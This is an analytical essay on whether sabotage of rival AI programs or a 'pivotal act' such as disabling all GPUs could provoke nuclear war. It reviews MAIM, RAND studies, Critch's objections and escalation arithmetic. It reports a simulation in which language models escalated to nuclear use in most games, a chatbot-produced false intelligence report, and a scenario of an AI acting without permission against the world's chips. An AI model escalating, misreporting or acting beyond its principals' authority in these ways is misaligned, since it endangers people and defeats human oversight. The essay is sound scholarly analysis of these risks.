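The result suggests that an American president who wanted to hold back after a cyberattack would face less public pressure to order air strikes, but it doesn't show what the president would want. Respondents read a clear account of what had happened, whereas officials might know only that a network had failed and have several theories about the cause. Support for air strikes is also a poor measure of willingness to use nuclear weapons, and the public in Russia or China may react differently.

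### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

AI models were much more likely to use nuclear weapons than Schneider's human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

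Payne also added accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. The program disclosed the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

Three times, a model's side launched an all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose to do so once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. The other two cases were accidents in games played by GPT-5.2. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, which it described as strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Both choices were already so extreme that a single random increase by the program turned them into all-out war, despite GPT-5.2's attempt to keep them limited.

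At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. The deadlines also limited the number of turns before defeat, which is different from having minutes to assess a warning.

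These results are weak evidence about human leaders, because the models faced no real consequences and the results depend partly on the accident rule Payne wrote. The comparison with the 9% in the human wargame is also imperfect, because human teams wrote one plan per scenario while the models played up to 40 turns against an opponent.

The simulation is better evidence about the advice a government might get if its staff consulted such models, though developers have since released stronger models that may behave differently. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the design but objects to sweeping conclusions drawn from it, including the claim that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

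### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 showed how an AI error can reach military commanders. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN later learned that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

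*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the military's usual format for such reports, which apparently made it look reliable.

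Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source thought the intelligence report had "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026) largely agrees in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. That may be too strong, since China could have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

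The incident involved no nuclear forces, but a similar mistake could be much worse after an attack on an AI program. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether a network failure was part of a first strike, get a confident wrong answer and pass it on in the usual format. Officials in the ship case had time to go back to the original evidence, but during a missile warning they might have only a few minutes.

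### Why earlier scares didn't lead to nuclear use

Nuclear-armed states have survived many false alarms. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed training data into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and ended the alarm within minutes. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite report of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan demanded an explanation instead of firing back.

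Intrusions have also ended without military retaliation. In 2020 American officials discovered that hackers had reached networks at many agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. That agency found the malicious code only on its business networks. Officials later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence, and the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

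Luck played some part in these outcomes, but so did precautions. Warning centers compare data from different kinds of sensors, launch procedures require more than one person, and governments keep direct lines for explaining accidents. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is not binding and doesn't ensure that the people deciding have accurate information.

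These precautions have worked mostly when nobody had just attacked the country. After an attack on its AI program, officials would be more willing to believe a warning, and the attack might have damaged the sensors and direct lines they would use to check it. An analysis from the Institute for Defense Analyses notes that nobody has experience of cyber operations during a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The first government to try such an operation against a rival's AI program would rely on precautions neither side had tested under those conditions.

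## Can sabotage be kept below the nuclear threshold?

One covert operation against an AI program would probably not draw a nuclear response. But preventing a superintelligence could take years of repeated operations, and each one gives the victim another chance to discover the campaign, misread it or run out of patience.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states under MAIM to escalate from espionage to cyberattacks and then to physical strikes. Starting with espionage gives both governments time to negotiate, and the target can take each step as a warning that harsher ones may follow.

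Their proposal includes several measures to limit the conflict. Rivals would tell each other in advance what sabotage they might carry out, so that the victim of a cyberattack could recognize it as a limited move with a known purpose. Developers would build data centers far from cities, where even a missile strike would kill few people. Governments would also open AI projects to some inspection, which should help a rival tell a bid for superintelligence from a data center that only runs a chatbot.

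A less intuitive measure is to leave AI projects somewhat vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a worried rival has less need of missiles if cyberattacks keep working. But weak security also helps thieves, including the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from advanced AI.

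These measures mostly reduce the victim's immediate losses. Building AI facilities in a desert saves lives, but it doesn't remove the victim's fear that the attacker will later dominate it. Announcing the steps helps only if the victim believes the attacker will stick to them.

### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress has no event as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack. A developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war.

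Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one activity does stand out, an "intelligence recursion" in which AIs do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. They think a huge fleet of AIs doing this would clearly justify sabotage. But AI already assists with AI research, so a rival would have to work out from the outside when people had stopped contributing much. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that if a recursion were too fast, states could agree on an earlier line.

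Proponents of MAIM also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down the US power grid. This is decent evidence that vague threats can work, but it is awkward for MAIM because the threat in this example deters the saboteur. A state considering sabotage of an American AI program would face the same threat.

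### Can rivals see each other's progress?

Rivals may also misjudge how far a project has come. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons. Spies can count chips and data centers, but these reveal little about better algorithms. This is partly why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too quick to follow. Rivals have to watch many frontier developers, some of which work at several sites. Finally, spying on a rival's AI is hard to distinguish from stealing it, so monitoring raises tension.

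Even good intelligence would produce mostly false alarms if real bids for superintelligence are rare. Suppose 1% of the large projects a government watches are real bids, and its analysts recognize 80% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If the government sabotaged every project they flagged, only about 14% of its targets would be real bids.

Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike first and so considers striking even earlier. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a similar worry in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with something close to paranoia.

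Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. A government that had never heard of MAIM could also panic over bad intelligence, and agreed inspections would make errors less likely. That is fair, but inspections require agreements that rivals haven't made. In the meantime, a government that has prepared its sabotage and announced when it would use it is probably quicker to act on a mistake.

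Officials would also have to sort true reports from false ones under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise at the think tank RAND in which players had to judge whether claims about China's AI progress were true.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

A damaged program can recover, and Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may eventually spread a training run over many sites, making it harder to disrupt. Delaney replies in a later essay that computing is still very centralized and would take a lot of time and money to protect. A developer who suspects tampering might also be unable to trust its own model for military work, so a small intrusion could delay it more than the visible damage suggests.

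Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A government that continues its AI program and is attacked loses about as much as one that gives up its program under threat, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

To see what a threat would need, count the position after giving up as zero. Let V be the value of finishing the program, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and C any further harm that the attack does. Carrying on is better if

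(1 − q)V > qC

If sabotage stops a state's AI program but does the state no further harm, carrying on is better for it than giving up whenever there is any chance of finishing. If sabotage works 80% of the time, giving up is better only when the further harm from being sabotaged is more than a quarter of the value of finishing. The attacker can threaten greater harm, such as a wider war, but then the sabotage is no longer limited.

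Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a state would keep racing despite a robust threat. If one did, they argue, the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They add that if the state ignored several rounds of mild sabotage, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps would presumably be more violent, so this argument does little to show that the conflict would stay below the nuclear threshold.

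### Who deters whom?

A nuclear-armed state can deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk an American superintelligence than a nuclear war, and do nothing. The United States could encourage this restraint by threatening massive retaliation and hardening its data centers, though Wildeford and Delaney call that risky too.

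China might also lack the means for a decisive conventional attack. Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state whose limited attacks had failed would have no decisive conventional option left to try before nuclear weapons. Delaney's list of actions China might take starts with cyberattacks, followed by unattributed sabotage, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes. It ends with nuclear weapons, used either against AI infrastructure or high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks the later actions are much less likely. Still, the saboteur could be the first to use a nuclear weapon if milder methods had failed and it still believed its survival was at stake. China would have to break its no-first-use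 pledge to do this.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as officials understand the stakes. The nuclear risk depends on whether the victim's leaders accept it by the time of the attack. A government that sees its AI program as ordinary industry will regard sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

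Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each protects and disperses its own. He bases this on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. A side that did see sudden defeat coming would have a strong reason to break the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of restricting anyone's progress.

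### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney has put rough numbers on the MAIM argument, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%. This means either that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power.
- If so, China will take actions that delay American AI development by at least six months: about 60%.
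- If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the whole sequence happens and slows AI development by at least six months. The estimate does not cover whether the resulting standoff would last, how often a single act of sabotage would work, or how likely nuclear war is.

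The more worrying outcome for nuclear risk is that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. On Delaney's figures, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. The United States might then move its AI development underground and continue, or it might retaliate. Delaney doesn't estimate how likely each response is.

The 25% may slightly understate MAIM's influence, because the second step requires actual attacks. A threat that made the United States slow down before anyone attacked would also count as a success for MAIM. The three inputs are Delaney's own judgments, offered as a way to organize the debate. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

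### RAND's studies of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash ask whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They list the variables that have made states more or less willing to attack a rival before it grows stronger, then consider how each applies to AGI. They are less inclined than Hendrycks and colleagues to expect such attacks.

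Much depends on what leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study raises a dilemma, because explaining to policymakers how much AI could change the world might be responsible but might also give them a reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on the race to AGI, says uncertainty could either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking large risks against a danger they can't measure.

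*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. As an illustration, suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages and 2 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 and leaves its victim with 1. Each country then gets one more point by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

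Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the situation less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated rounds, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of an AI.

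Nuclear risk can have a similar effect. In the illustration above, sabotage is worth only one extra point. If a country would lose 100 points in a nuclear war, it does better by holding back when it thinks its sabotage adds more than a 1% chance of such a war. So whether mutual sabotage is the natural outcome depends heavily on how dangerous governments think sabotage is.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries without the option of sabotage. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. They choose at the same time, have the same information, and know that exactly one of them will develop AGI. They tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of going faster. If the perceived risks are greater, they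 may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This suggests that a government could slow its rival without an attack by convincing it that the risks are real. The model can't be used to compare this approach with sabotage, since it assumes that one country always develops AGI.

### The CNAS report on China

American analysts have begun to publicly discuss attacks on Chinese AI. *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came out on August 27, 2026. It examines how AGI could shift power between the United States and China. Its proposals include a scenario exercise to work out when and how the United States should intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

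The report's executive summary and recommendations don't mention military strikes. Strikes became the center of the debate after an online event in early September, where Stokes discussed options ranging from diplomacy, espionage and cyber operations to strikes on the data centers that train or run a Chinese AGI. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (蕃新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, reports that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need before taking such extreme measures. Stokes also acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the report as a call for the country to begin preparing drills.

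The report also concludes that reaching AGI first would not automatically give either country global dominance, because that country would still have to turn the technology into economic, military and political power. If so, a government that learned of a Chinese breakthrough would have some time to try other responses before deciding whether to bomb.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to risk a war between two nuclear powers by attacking data centers over what China might do with them. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall also calls the idea of bombing data centers irresponsible, but says it is taking hold in capitals around the world.

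The sharpest Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger Chinese nuclear arsenal, which he described as the final card in a military confrontation, and said these measures were meant to deter a war.

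Hu holds no government post, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. But it shows how quickly a proposal for a limited strike can prompt demands for an unlimited response. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stating the steps of an escalation ladder in advance, which would give people in both countries more occasions to make such demands.

### How small risks add up

Quiet sabotage is less provocative than a missile strike, but it usually delays a program for less time. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Unless the victim gives up early, the attacker would need many operations to delay the program that long.

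Suppose each round of sabotage carries a 2% chance of nuclear escalation. If the rounds are independent, the chance of escalation over ten rounds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After 34 rounds it is about 50%.

A more violent attack can therefore be no riskier overall than a milder one if it delays the program for much longer. The following numbers are invented, and the goal is to delay the program by 20 months.

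| | Quiet sabotage | Strikes on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from each operation | 2 months | 10 months |
| Nuclear risk of each operation | 2% | 8% |
| Operations needed | 10 | 2 |
| Total nuclear risk | 18% | 15% |

An attacker who compared only the risk of the next operation would always choose quiet sabotage and end up running the larger total risk. But if each strike carried a 15% risk instead of 8%, the total for two strikes would be 28%, and quiet sabotage would be much safer. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which case is more realistic.

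The risk may also change from round to round. Even if each covert operation has only a 10% chance of discovery, the victim has a 65% chance of discovering at least one of ten. It might then look back at earlier failures, realize that it has been under attack for a year and respond to the whole campaign. If the nuclear risk starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point each round, the cumulative risk over ten rounds is about 49%.

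On the other hand, 18% is too high if the main uncertainty is about what kind of leader the attacker faces. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the victim's leader would never use nuclear weapons over sabotage, and a 10% chance that the leader would do so with 20% probability in each round. The risk in the first round is still 2%, but over ten rounds it is only about 9%. Each round without nuclear retaliation is some evidence that the leader would never retaliate that way. An attacker could also stop after a warning such as a nuclear alert, if the victim gave one before using nuclear weapons.

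### Uncertain attribution

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack confidently enough for a government to act. Doubts about attribution can hold back retaliation. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that China ruined a training run, a 25% chance that Russia did, and a 15% chance that the cause was criminals, an insider or the AI itself. A president who wants 90% confidence before using force would wait. Attacking China on this evidence would carry a 40% chance of hitting the wrong party.

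That second possibility makes deniable sabotage dangerous for bystanders. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. Americans who think of AI as a race with China might blame China anyway. Wildeford and Delaney add that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits, which would make a false trail more convincing. Training runs also sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and governments that expect sabotage may mistake these failures for attacks.

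A government's response to an attack can depend on whom it blames. RAND's *Infinite Potential* includes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acting as the president's senior national security advisers faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that guessed wrong might threaten a country whose help it needed.

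Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a state from racing even if nobody identifies the saboteur. That may be true of the threat in general, but it doesn't fit well with their other claim, that early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that attributes a failed training run to a software error won't recognize the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may try to negotiate with a government that can't stop the attacks.

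An attacker could privately admit responsibility to the victim's leaders and explain what would make it end the sabotage. That would protect bystanders from being wrongly blamed and make the warning clear, but it would also remove the doubt about who was responsible that was holding back retaliation.

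## Could a pivotal act be designed so that nobody retaliates?

A pivotal act would in principle give a nuclear-armed victim only one occasion to retaliate, whereas repeated sabotage gives it a new one each time. Careful design could make nuclear retaliation less likely, but it probably couldn't make the act safe, because the victims would still wonder what else the attacker meant to do with an AI that powerful.

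### "Burn all GPUs"

The standard example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He argues that a developer that somehow built a safe AI would therefore have to use it to stop the others. He uses the example to indicate roughly how powerful that AI would need to be.

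Yudkowsky uses burning the chips as an example of a pivotal act but doesn't recommend it. The tiny machines that found and burned the chips would have to work all over the world in very complicated surroundings, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He means the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He also chose it because every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable, and when someone objects to this one, he can truthfully answer that he isn't proposing it.

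*AGI Ruin* also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform and that would still stop everyone else. If that is right, other governments would have good reason to be afraid, because an AI that could shut down every rival project would be dangerous to them whoever owned it.

Yudkowsky later suggested a subtler act, according to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. The AI would alter all GPUs so that nobody could use them to build AGI. This might leave more of the ordinary economy running, but governments would eventually discover that someone had tampered with chips throughout their countries.

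In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky discusses pivotal acts in terms of alignment and says almost nothing about how nuclear-armed governments would respond. The closest he comes is a remark that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Three years later, Barnett and Scher asked whether other countries could retaliate against a state that used AI to seek a decisive advantage, but only as one of about 400 open research questions.

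The LessWrong essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly slowly, its owner won't have GPU-melting machines and will have to rely on ordinary sabotage, followed by elaborate monitoring to prevent new projects. It warns that such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict. According to the essay, a government is more likely than a company to try this, and the nuclear risk would be higher if one did.

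Monitoring is also a problem for stronger versions of the pivotal act. Because factories can replace burned chips, a single event is enough only if nobody tries to rebuild. The attacker therefore has to remain able to interfere in every country for years.

### Features that might lower the risk

A government might retaliate because its people are angry, because it wants the attacker to undo the act, because it fears for its nuclear weapons, or because it expects the attacker to dominate it later.

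An act that killed nobody would remove most of the anger but not the fear of domination. Such an act would also be hard to carry out. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex hit only a few sites in one country, yet they disrupted services that people with diabetes rely on. Disabling advanced chips everywhere would interrupt far more services, and the attacker would not foresee all of the failures.

Sparing nuclear forces and their networks would remove the most urgent motive for retaliation, the fear of losing the weapons within hours. It wouldn't make anyone less angry or less worried about the following years. "Burn all GPUs", taken literally, would not meet this condition, because the El Capitan supercomputer that simulates American nuclear weapons runs on similar chips. To make exceptions, the attacker would need to know which computers each country's nuclear forces use. A government might also be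 alarmed to see how precisely the attack had avoided its nuclear systems.

If the attacker hid its identity, the victim would have no clear target for retaliation but would be just as frightened. Very few organizations could disable advanced chips worldwide, and most of the obvious suspects are American. An American attacker would therefore gain little by hiding, while others would gain much more because the United States might be blamed for their attack.

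A fast pivotal act removes one reason for the victim to use force, which is to stop the act before it is complete. If the act were slow, the victim would have time to bomb the attacker's data centers, perhaps with nuclear weapons if nothing else would work. But speed does not protect the attacker from retaliation afterwards, because the victim's nuclear-armed submarines would still be at sea. It also leaves no time for warnings or negotiation.

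Disabling chips in every country, including the attacker's own, would make the act look less like an attempt to win a race, since an American attacker would destroy mostly American property. This would be less convincing evidence of good intentions if the attacker kept the AI that carried out the act, because no other country would then have a comparable one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to treat a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a severe national security emergency. Destroying the attacker's AI as well would be much more convincing, but then nobody could stop other countries from rebuilding.

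Including every country also increases the number of governments that might retaliate. Suppose each of the eight other nuclear-armed states had an independent 2% chance of responding with nuclear weapons. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%.

Explaining the act in advance might keep victims from mistaking it for the start of a nuclear attack. But they would have little reason to believe the explanation, and the warning would give them time to hide chips or attack first. Compensation would reduce the material loss and perhaps some of the pressure to undo the act. But a government that feared for its independence would probably not accept money in exchange for it, especially from an attacker whose AI could soon make today's large sums trivial.

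### A promise not to use the advantage

A believable guarantee against later coercion would remove the strongest remaining motive to retaliate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the closely related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if very powerful AI made that easy.

Even a sincere promise of restraint can fail to reassure other states, for two reasons. First, a penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look small to a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take over and existing ones may be tempted by power they never expected to have.

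Making a large sacrifice up front wouldn't show that a state will be restrained. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war now, so it would be at least as willing to make the sacrifice. An American attacker therefore couldn't prove much by destroying its own chips.

Patell and Guest see somewhat more promise in costs that an attacking state recovers by behaving well. For example, the state could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. It would have to value those assets more than world domination, which is a hard condition to meet.

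The strongest option is to make coercion impossible, for instance by building AI that reliably refuses to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Even if someone did, other countries would need proof that the known systems refused and that there were no secret systems. The restriction would also have to cover weapons that the AI helped invent indirectly and any later AI that it helped build.

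*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers enforcing such limits through the chips themselves. A guarantee could preserve the overall balance of power or, more narrowly, ensure only that a state's AI development didn't undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. The narrower guarantee fits a pivotal act better, since the act is bound to shift the balance. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware might still take several years to develop. An attacker in a hurry therefore couldn't count on it.

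Accepting limits like these has a precedent. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could still retaliate then, so restraint was also in the United States' own interest. An attacker that no longer feared retaliation would have less reason to keep its promise.

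### Secrecy against reassurance

Much of what would reassure the victims would also help them defeat the act. If the attacker warned them in detail beforehand, they would know what to protect and whom to attack. Afterwards, they would want to inspect the attacker's AI, but inspectors who learned how it worked might help their own government build another, which the act was meant to prevent.

The attacker could keep its plan secret and then admit responsibility within minutes of the attack. This would shorten the most confusing period and let the victims' leaders ask questions. But it wouldn't solve the inspection problem, and governments would find the attacker's next promise harder to believe because it had just deceived all of them.

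Outside inspectors might be able to confirm a few simple facts without learning how to copy the AI, such as how many advanced chips were still running at a given site. Ruling out a hidden site elsewhere would be much harder. Patell and Guest think that might require relatively invasive tracking of computing across the whole country.

### If they can disable chips, can they disable missiles?

A pivotal act also shows every government what the attacker can do. Someone who has just disabled all the advanced chips in Russia might be able to disable Russia's missiles next.

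An attacker that can disable a state's AI chips could not necessarily disable its nuclear forces. AI chips are commercial products in large, visible buildings, while nuclear forces use specialized equipment that states isolate and hide, so disarming a nuclear state is a separate and probably much harder problem. But leaders would have to judge this within hours, after an event that most of their advisers had thought impossible. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as disarming strikes become more feasible, all nuclear powers have to assume that their forces are at greater risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised it. A government that had just lost its AI chips would find it hard to rule this out.

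Patell and Guest think adversaries will be easier to reassure if they doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. A successful pivotal act would largely remove the first two doubts, making reassurance much harder.

An act that harms nobody could still bring a government close to nuclear use, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the act, the government put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the attacker would get it at 50%, and the chance that the attacker would then use it for conquest at 40%. The danger of subjugation was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. If the act raises each of the first two chances to 90%, the danger becomes 32%. A guarantee would have to cut the chance of conquest from 40% to about 12% to bring the danger back to 10%. The act might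 well raise the chance of conquest instead, since the attacker has just used force on everyone. If it rose to 50%, the danger would be about 41%, slightly above the level at which the leader in the earlier model would consider a limited nuclear strike.

The demonstration might instead frighten victims out of retaliating, if they concluded that their missiles wouldn't work or that the attacker's next move would be worse. The most dangerous impression is probably that their weapons still work but soon may not.

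### If a company or an AI did it

If a company carried out a pivotal act, the victim could blame the company or its home state. Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private group's actions if the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. A frightened government might retaliate against the home state without waiting for a legal finding. In 2001 the United States attacked Afghanistan after the Taliban government refused to hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, which was not part of that government.

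An American company would find it especially hard to convince China that it had acted alone. DeepMind, which is based in London, built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. But Chinese military researchers consistently linked AlphaGo's abilities to American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have since won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, which would make a denial harder to believe.

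The host government might be as surprised as everyone else, but it would struggle to prove it, though the failure of its own chips would help a little. Leaving the company alone would look like approval. The government's natural reaction would be to send police or soldiers to take over the company and its AI. To other governments, this would look very much like the outcome they feared, because a superpower would now control the AI that had just disabled theirs.

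If an AI acted without anyone's permission, the host and the victims would both want to stop it, and they might cooperate to shut it down. Threats of punishment wouldn't affect an AI the way they affect a government, so the main reason for a nuclear strike would be to destroy the machines it ran on. Other states might consider a strike if the host couldn't or wouldn't destroy the machines itself. They would also have to judge whether the host was lying, since a government that had ordered the act would have a strong reason to blame a runaway AI.

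### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks developers shouldn't plan pivotal acts at all. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) responds to an argument Critch had heard from dozens of people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, at least a dozen of whom meant it seriously. The argument is that unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build it, so the first group to build safe AGI should use it to destroy the others' hardware.

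Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the first group doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

Critch also argues that intending a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A developer planning to attack its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate that, and they may come to distrust outsiders and each other. Employees leave and talk, and competitors who learn of the plan will race harder and take more risks because they fear for their property and even their safety. Once the developer has a powerful AI, it will also feel pressure to use the AI before anyone can intervene.

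Critch writes mainly about companies, but the argument seems stronger when applied to nuclear-armed states. A government that learned of such a plan years ahead could steal the technology or sabotage the developer, and it might put its nuclear forces on higher alert as the date approached. Even if the act were gentle, the attacker would then face a more frightened opponent.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI developers should build the means to do it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives an example in which several states and companies install devices that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Who controls these devices matters a great deal for nuclear risk, because if China uses its own device to shut down equipment in China, the United States hasn't attacked it.

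Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run this system, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He meant "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, whereas a vague process only sounds less frightening. Another commenter asked whether the system would fire a missile into China or Russia if it found a rogue AI there. These questions show that a shared process reduces coercion but does not necessarily end it. If eight of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, the risk of nuclear retaliation by the ninth would remain.

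Other critics doubt that outsiders would help in time. One commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and thought supporters of pivotal acts were simply more pessimistic about convincing global institutions. A long reply to the second essay distinguishes the risk that a group causes a disaster from the risk that one happens anyway. A cautious group that refuses to act may cause no harm itself and still let another developer destroy the world.

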